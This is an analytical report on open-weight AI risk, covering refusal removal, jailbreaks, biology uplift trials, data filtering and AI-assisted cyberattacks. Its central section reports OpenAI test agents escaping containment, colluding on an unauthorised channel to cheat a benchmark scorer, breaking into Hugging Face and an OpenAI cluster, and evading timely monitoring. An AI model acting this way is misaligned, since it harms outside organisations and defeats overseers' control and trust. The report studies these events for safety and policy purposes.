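CAISI calls its refusal results a lower bound because it tried to get around the refusals only by rewording requests. It did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests even with the best jailbreak, someone who can only type requests gets help with 10% of them, while someone who can change the weights gets help with at least 10% and possibly all of them.

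Other tests suggest that the true figure is close to all of them. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy West Point ran a pilot test on "abliterated" open-weight models, which are copies with the refusals already removed, and found an "almost complete absence of guardrails". People publish such copies, so a user doesn't need the skill to make one.

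These results also show why a good jailbreak score gives little reassurance. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's responses less detailed, but OpenAI's altered model lost no quality on the general tests.

Jailbreaks work on closed models too. According to The Next Web, the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that work on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, but Google and xAI can fix those for every user at once. Some developers now offer separate filters for open-weight models. One of them, Mistral's Shieldstral, checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Such filters help a company that hosts a model for customers and wants to stop abuse, but someone with a private copy can leave the filter off.

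A refusal score for an open-weight model is still useful because it shows how the hosted version will respond to casual users and gives some indication of how much care the developer took. Z.ai published no safeguard results or safety framework for GLM-5.2. To estimate what a determined person could do with a model, an evaluator has to remove the refusals and then measure the model's capability.

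### gpt-oss, trained for harm before release

In 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI played the part of an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train a finished one further. OpenAI removed the model's refusals, then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. It did not release either copy.

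The biology copy could search the web. OpenAI compared it with a version of its own closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with the best open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | practical know-how that is hard to find in print | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
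| ProtocolQA | errors in published laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | worse | no clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | errors in unpublished protocols | worse | clearly better |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer, while the trained copy scored above the expert baseline of 20%. This is the clearest example of refusals hiding an ability the model already had. The trained copy scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training on that task.

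The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the trained copies did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. These results are less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, where o3 was ahead on three out of four.

The extra training did little to improve hacking. OpenAI trained its copy on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In the five simulated networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor task management, such as stopping too early or losing time to slow commands. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker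 could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of some software, but hardly on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add at most a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, and released the model. The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, which would presumably have raised their scores too.

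Its absolute conclusion is less well supported. OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat. It had judged o3 to be below that level and used o3 as the baseline for comparison. But a month earlier OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology as a precaution. So a model slightly below o3 was not far below one that OpenAI considered potentially dangerous. OpenAI was also assessing a release it wanted to make, although it described its tests in enough detail for others to see their limits.

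OpenAI's finding that extra training barely improves hacking also looks less like a worst case than it did in 2025. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3, the score on ExploitBench more than doubled. Z.ai used far broader training than OpenAI's 264 puzzles and started from a model that was much better at long tasks. OpenAI's finding may have been true of gpt-oss but not of the open-weight models of 2026.

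### What newer open-weight models change

Today, gpt-oss offers nothing extra to an attacker who can run a larger model, because better open-weight models are available. OpenAI's main argument for releasing gpt-oss was that even a copy given extra training fell short of o3 on average. By spring 2026, people could download Kimi K2.6, which scored higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index of general ability without any extra training.

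Open-weight models have probably also passed the capability level that led Anthropic to put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT Agent followed in July. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. The comparison has no separate biology score, but SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks.

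So OpenAI and Anthropic put extra safeguards around models that were probably weaker than GLM-5.2, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove any safeguards it has. Wallace and colleagues had warned that open-weight models could become dangerous through a series of small steps, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

Both companies acted because they could not rule out that their models would help someone make a weapon, though neither had shown that they would. Only people working in a laboratory can show whether such help makes a difference there.

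### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest public experiment on this question took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to teach themselves techniques that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

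Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would have blocked some questions. Participants got a list of goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also contained useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

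| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, completing all three core tasks, but nine successes in total are too few to show much. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

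The smaller measures favour AI somewhat. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group got that far. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.6. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. These results suggest that mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest advantage, and that a very large one is unlikely.

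### Answering questions and doing the work

Novices did much better with AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which is always larger than the ratio of success rates when AI helps.) Even 3.4 is above the range Hong and colleagues found plausible for a typical laboratory task. But on one set of long virology questions, novices scored lower with AI (0.53) than without it (0.58).

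The skills needed in the laboratory trial help explain the difference. Growing cells takes a steady hand, clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people learn more easily by watching someone. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Novices also could not tell when a model was wrong. When the task was to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group sent in its first orders sooner than the other group but got them right no more often. An expert might have noticed the errors, which is one reason tests written by experts in technical language can overstate how much a model will help a beginner.

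Between the second and the eighth week, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. Better training in using AI might therefore have produced a larger effect.

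The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a malicious person would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry a project through from start to finish. But a real attempt could last longer than eight weeks, and the person making it could be a trained biologist. The trial included no trained biologists, who are better able than novices to use a model's advice and catch its mistakes.

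The trial is most informative about the open-weight models available in spring 2026. Participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, at about GPT-5's level, so V4 Pro was probably somewhat better than the models participants used for most of the trial. If the results carry over, a novice with V4 Pro probably had only a modest advantage over a novice with a search engine. Newer models are considerably better, and no comparable trial has established how much more they help.

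The lag between open-weight and closed models therefore has different consequences in biology than in hacking. An open-weight model that catches up on a cyber range can carry out the same attack by itself, but if it catches up on virology questions, someone still has to turn its answers into laboratory work. In the trial, about 94% of people failed at that, with or without AI. A developer deciding whether to publish a model cannot count on the failure rate staying this high, since the weights will still be available when people have learned to use AI better.

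### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material, so that an attacker who removed its refusals would uncover no hidden ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They searched the training text for terms connected with biological threats and removed documents that contained several. In one version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents before removal and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

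The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Earlier methods tried to suppress such knowledge after training, and attackers could typically undo them within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best of the older methods that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

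That is a large improvement over a weak starting point. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. At the processor speed assumed earlier for GLM-5.3, training a model of this size on that much text takes less than a day on a single data-centre processor. (Both figures are the author's calculations.) The experiment shows that filtering stops a casual attacker, but not whether it would stop one with a budget of millions of dollars, as in OpenAI's hypothetical case.

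Later work supports the basic finding. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford (2026) found that an attacker needs orders of magnitude more computing power to undo filtering than to undo suppression applied after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the text and also suppressed the unwanted knowledge throughout training, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much of that text as a model protected by filtering alone. The result is promising, but the leading open-weight models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and it is not yet known whether the protection grows or shrinks at that size.

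OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI filtered out harmful text and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made those cuts. A model trained on half as much text about a subject can evidently still learn most of it. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more, accepting the loss of some harmless documents, and their stricter filter removed over 8% of all documents.

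O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was put into the prompt, as a search tool would do. Adding one of the older methods to filtering helped against this, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied documents. Filtering therefore protects better against people who don't know what to look for than against those who already have the relevant papers.

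The evidence is weaker for biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences. Some developers have left data on dangerous viruses out of training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still be able to recover the abilities this was meant to remove. An earlier study had improved some of these abilities in Evo 2, a DNA model, by training it on the virus data its developers had excluded. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so that result cannot show how much of the protection was lost.

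Filtering also denies the knowledge to vaccine researchers and other legitimate users. The same protein study mentions a different technique that produces two models, one with the sensitive ability and one without. A developer could publish the model without the ability and give the other only to people it trusts. This would apply capability containment to one subject instead of a whole model.

Filtering training text looks much less useful against hacking. Dangerous virology is a fairly small and separate body of knowledge, and a model can lack it and still be good at most other things. Finding and exploiting flaws depends on understanding how programs work, which is also what customers pay for in a coding model. After training largely on programming and finding flaws, GLM-5.3 became better at exploits than Z.ai had intended. A developer who removed enough text to prevent that would probably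 have a model few programmers wanted.

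## The Hugging Face intrusion: closed models leave a test environment

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. The attacking models were closed, and Hugging Face investigated with an open-weight one, so the incident quickly became part of the dispute over open weights.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark that Z.ai also used for GLM-5.3. It had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full capability. The isolation around the test failed, and the models reached the internet and then Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" when it confirmed its role on 21 July.

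| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that agents in training have reached the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 9–13 July | Agents carry out the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
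| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym.

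On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Hugging Face could not identify the model even with more than 17,000 recorded events to study. It was neither of these, and OpenAI traced the activity to its own test. Otherwise, people might still be counting the case as a possible open-weight attack.

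METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research later examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel to help each other cheat on the benchmark. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

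The agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Early accounts described the break-in as a search for the benchmark's answers, but within four hours of setting up their channel, the agents had found a general way to produce answers. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

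The difficulty of the test contributed too. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their channel. The agents rarely gave up, and as they spent more effort on a task, some tried increasingly risky ways around it.

METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the data and limited the review to the agents' behaviour, almost all of it between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the only evidence on those comes from OpenAI.

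### What GLM-5.2 did

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It did not name that model in its disclosure. Hugging Face attributes only the later analysis to GLM-5.2, although some news reports, including *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), credit a Chinese open-weight model with detecting the attack.

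Hugging Face began that analysis with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the large numbers of real attack commands it had to submit. ABI Research names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, although Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't identify the models or their developers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Its analysis agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It later used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the commands that the attacking agents had encrypted.

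GLM-5.2 was much worse at hacking than the models it was investigating, with less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench. It was still useful because working out from a log what an attacker did is easier than finding a new way into a company's servers.

### Does the incident count against open weights?

The simplest reading of the Hugging Face intrusion is that it has no bearing on open-weight models, because closed models carried it out. OpenAI's control of the weights did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test. Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had got into the live systems of outside organisations. All three involved a test environment run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI also reports that its models reached the public internet during one of Irregular's tests because of a configuration mistake.

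So the incident is no evidence that open-weight models had caused harm by July, and it is poor evidence that closed models are more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most capable models, ran hacking tests on a large scale, and kept records they could search afterwards. Nobody can search the records of everyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2. If a downloaded copy had left its test environment and broken into a company, whoever was running it might not have noticed, and would have had little reason to announce it.

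### The same ability without a developer

Perrigo reports that many people feared worse attacks once open-weight models caught up. OpenAI also expects models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If open-weight models lag by AISI's four to seven months, counted from mid-July, they would catch up between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. They will probably take longer, because AISI counts from a closed model's release and OpenAI had not released the research model.

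Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be close to GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither ever solved AISI's Zero Energy range, although two models that fail the same hard test can still differ a lot. But GPT-5.6 Sol did only a small part of the work in the Hugging Face intrusion, and an open-weight model that matched GPT-5.6 Sol would not necessarily match the research model.

Hacking skill was only part of the cause. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model rewarded agents for probing the limits of their environment, and that they did so increasingly during the run. An open-weight model with the same hacking skill but different training might stop when a task looked impossible. It might also be more prone to probing, since its developer may not have checked for this behaviour.

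The setting also made a large difference. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. Someone running an open-weight model could write similar instructions at almost no cost, but it is unknown whether they would work as well on a model with different training.

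The fear also rests on the idea that a closed model's developer can step in. OpenAI could have, but didn't in time. Its alert came six days after the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, when Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what these agents had done.

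OpenAI's control was more useful afterwards, when the company stopped the test runs, gave investigators the transcripts, and deactivated and encrypted the research model. Z.ai could do none of this for a copy of GLM-5.2 on someone else's server. Closed models therefore have a real advantage, but during an attack it depends on the developer monitoring the model.

### A model the defender controls

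Hugging Face concluded that defenders should prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a capable model that runs on their own machines. Using a local model avoided refusals and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice and recommends that security teams relying on a commercial model test it on real malicious material in advance.

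David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The filters that blocked its staff would also block some attackers who sent the same material, a benefit Sacks's argument leaves out.

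The case against banning Chinese open-weight models is stronger. The US government was reportedly considering a ban on the leading ones that month. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. This is true only if no American open-weight model could have done the job, which nobody seems to have tested. Hugging Face could also have investigated without AI, but more slowly.

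Developers of closed models can also vet defenders and then relax the filters for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the attack. Vetted access gives defenders a stronger model than GLM-5.2, but they have to apply before they need it and must still send sensitive data to another company. A small firm may prefer it anyway, because GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware.

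Several of the most vocal companies had a commercial interest in open or closed models. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run them, and after the incident it led a new alliance for open-source security tools. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not join. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not support a ban on open weights, but wanted the government to test all models, open or closed, above a certain level of ability before release.

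The incident is a good argument for keeping models like GLM-5.2 available, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights of models that are better at hacking. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and still did the job, so Hugging Face would have lost nothing in July if developers had withheld anything more capable. But a defender who has to find new flaws before an attacker does may need a stronger model.

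### Why one kind of containment says little about the other

OpenAI failed at agent containment, because running agents left their assigned environment. Capability containment appears to have held. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any outsider gaining use of the research model, and the company still controlled the weights when it locked them away.

The intrusion cannot show whether restricting access to an ability slows its spread, because it did not change that spread. Even if the closed models had never left the test environment, Moonshot could have published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and everyone could have downloaded it. The intrusion also didn't bring the release forward, since Moonshot got neither weights nor training data from it.

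This rules out two plausible arguments. One is that OpenAI's failure proves access restrictions are useless, so developers may as well publish everything. The other is that agents have now escaped, so governments must stop open releases. Either policy might be right for other reasons. Evidence about capability containment has to come from cases where people got an ability that a developer was withholding. Forlini describes one from June, when reports of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards led the US government to block the model's distribution.

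An agent could turn the first kind of failure into the second by copying a model's weights to an outside server. This is plausible because between 13 and 19 July the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

Amodei's proposal would also make agent containment more important. More testing before release would mean more tests like OpenAI's, run with reduced refusals, and each one needs effective isolation.

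### Isolation becomes the user's job

Whoever runs an agent on an open-weight model is responsible for containing it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, less internet access and automated monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Open-weight models come with none of these protections. theCUBE Research notes that a company running its own model takes over the patching and isolation, and has to check where the model came from.

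Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000 if each incident was a single run. At that rate, a company that ran a thousand similar tests would have about a 2% chance of an incident, and users of a popular open-weight model who together ran a million could expect about 21. These are the author's rough estimates, and they assume the same rate for other models and users. Ordinary office work should cause fewer incidents per run than Anthropic's hacking exercises, but many users will have weaker isolation than a professional testing company.

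The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to isolate agents as if they were adversarial. For many jobs this is simpler than what OpenAI was attempting. An agent that only reads log files can run on a machine with no internet access or working passwords, because it needs neither. A programming agent that installs software and changes live systems is much harder to confine without making it useless.

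This kind of isolation prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants the agent to attack someone, because the owner will connect it to the internet.

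## Attacks of 2025 and 2026: was an open-weight model needed?

Since 2025, attackers have used AI agents against governments, companies and schools, and news reports often describe the AI as open source. In the best-documented case, investigators named the open-weight model, but the attacks it carried out failed and the attacker succeeded manually. No public evidence shows that a successful attack depended on recent progress in open-weight models. Such attacks may have gone undetected, because people who run a model on their own hardware leave little trace of using it.

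### What would tie an attack to open-weight progress

An attack counts as a consequence of open-weight progress if investigators know which model the attacker used, the model did work that mattered to the result, and the attacker could not have done the same with an older open-weight model, a closed model or ordinary hacking tools. The last condition applies the idea of marginal risk to a single attack.

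If the model is not named, nobody can tell how old it was or whether its weights were public. If an open-weight model from 2024 would have done just as well, keeping the newest weights private would not have prevented the attack. The attacker could have used a closed model instead only if its developer would not have refused the work or shut down the account.

The test is strict and can miss a kind of harm that Saxe, a security researcher, considers likely. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task limits most cybercrime, but that a privately run agent could help with many tasks at once. An open-weight model might then make thousands of attacks a little cheaper without being necessary for any of them. Only statistics on many attacks could reveal this effect.

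### Espionage with a closed model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

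The model that did most of the work is known, and it was closed. So in 2025 a capable group could automate much of an espionage campaign without an open-weight model, despite Anthropic's safeguards.

Anthropic banned the group's accounts over the following ten days. The group could have avoided this by using a downloaded model, but that model would have been weaker. By the summer of 2026, this disadvantage had shrunk. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.6 is newer than any Claude model the group could have used. By then, a similar campaign could probably have run on downloaded weights.

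Other attackers have combined open-weight and closed models. BestHub's *Hackers Pipeline FortiGate Attacks with DeepSeek and Claude; OpenClaw Compromises 30,000 Instances* describes a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in early 2026. Most of the firewalls had exposed login pages and weak passwords. DeepSeek may have done some work that Claude refused, but ordinary tools have long been able to break into targets like these.

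### Taiwan: open-source software, unnamed model

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on a government that the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Over four days, AI agents got into 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* says the attack then "hit" the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream's own, milder claim that the agents were scanning these organisations for weaknesses.

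Axios wrote that the attackers used "open-source AI agents", which accurately describes the two agent frameworks they used, Hermes and OpenClaw. A framework gives a language model tools, memory and a loop to work in, but someone has to connect it to a model. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* puts its framework in the same category as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It-daily's *Autonomous AI agent frameworks evolve rapidly* reports that Hermes and OpenClaw can both run on OpenAI's models or on Claude. An attacker can therefore use open-source agents with a closed model.

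CyberScoop and TechRadar go further and say the models were open source too. TechRadar counts eight of them. But Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in the same TechRadar article, points out that Dream's report does not identify the model. He says it describes up to eight subagents working at once. The eight "models" are probably these subagents, which could all have run on a single model. That model may well have been open-weight, but until someone names it, nobody can say whether it was recent.

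The attackers told the model that they were doing authorised security testing. This suggests they had not removed its refusals, because they would otherwise have had little need for a cover story. The cover story doesn't help show whether the model was open-weight or closed, because both kinds refuse some requests.

The agents clearly did important work, ranking possible ways in, changing course when one failed, and looking for alternatives online. Hogue-Spears notes that ordinary scanners have tested thousands of addresses at machine speed for twenty years, and that the new element was connecting findings from different systems. But every confirmed way in was a familiar configuration or password mistake. A skilled human team could have found the same openings, though probably not in four days. Dream also gives much of the credit to the attackers' engineering, writing that such a system "takes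 more work than 'just' running a model".

Dream's evidence is hard for others to check. According to Hogue-Spears, Dream's report includes no confirmation from the victims. Hogue-Spears also writes that the report's summary says the attackers installed backdoors, but its detailed account says a login requirement stopped them. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* adds that neither Taiwan nor Dream has formally confirmed who the attackers were or where they came from.

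### An attacker who chose DeepSeek

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the model used in a different campaign. A Chinese-speaking attacker ran DeepSeek inside the Hermes framework and gave it orders through Telegram. Together, the attacker and the model tried to break into more than 460 targets.

The researchers recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which DeepSeek worked by itself after the first instruction. It chose a product with a known flaw, found 84 installations, and stopped when their settings blocked the attack. It then compared ten families of software and picked one with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and checked roughly 40. Three ran a vulnerable version, but a login requirement blocked the attack.

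The attacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. DeepSeek's part in the campaign fails the test's second condition because the work it did by itself led to no break-in. Unit 42 says the model's attempt failed narrowly and that less carefully configured targets would have been breached. Unit 42 also says the model did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, which seems too high an estimate for a session that checked about 40 addresses.

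A closed model may have contributed to the successful attacks. The attacker had given OpenAI's Codex full access to the folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns notable. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so this is only a suspicion. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker.

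The attacker also did not need DeepSeek's weights. The requests went to DeepSeek's own servers, so the company could have monitored them and closed the account, as OpenAI did. If DeepSeek had kept its weights secret and sold the same service, the attacker would have had the same tool. Unit 42 concludes that the Western companies' controls probably hindered the attacker, who then chose the most permissive model. The case is good evidence that a host's safeguards can drive attackers elsewhere, but it provides little evidence about the danger of publishing weights.

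Accounts of the campaign can obscure these details. IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) correctly says the attacks used "popular open-weight LLMs", but this could suggest that the attacker ran a private copy. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) is an entry in an incident database. Its AI-generated summary links the AI-driven attacks to stolen data, although the confirmed thefts were manual. Anyone counting entries in the database could easily record this one as a successful attack by an open-weight model.

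The print-server campaign that Ezra and Zhang describe is a stronger candidate for an attack that needed an open-weight model, because its agents ran on one and evidently did important work. It is less clear that the attackers needed a recent model, since others have exploited new flaws even faster with no sign that they needed AI. Researchers could test this by giving an older open-weight model the same task on an isolated copy of the software.

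### Black October

In October 2026, critical flaws in widely used software became public in such quick succession that people began to speak of "Black October". The best known is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP. An attacker could use them to take over a server, and every PHP version of the past decade had at least one of them. PHP runs about 70% of websites, according to *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026).

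The security company Calif, working in an OpenAI programme, and Google-owned Wiz found the PHP2Shell flaws separately (Silcock, 2026, *Is this the new cyber normal?*). They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed models. A 2024 audit had already pointed out one of the flaws, but PHP's maintainers had more urgent problems, could not agree on a fix, and knew of no way to exploit it.

In October, GitLab, which many organisations use to store and build their software, fixed two flaws that it rated at maximum severity. The more serious one affected every version since 2014. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) credits a researcher known as joaxcar, who had reported four such flaws in a month, and mentions no AI model.

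| Flaw | Found by | AI model named | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, fixed 21 October | Calif and Wiz | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon | attempts before the fix, confirmed break-ins later |
| GitLab, fixed 12 October | joaxcar | none | attempt on Alpine Linux, 20–21 October |
| GitLab, fixed 21 October | joaxcar | none | none known by 22 October |

OpenAI said that AI had found PHP2Shell before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Attackers still began exploiting it before the fix was out. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts. Careless disclosure helped the attackers. According to Silcock, the PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and the company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early.

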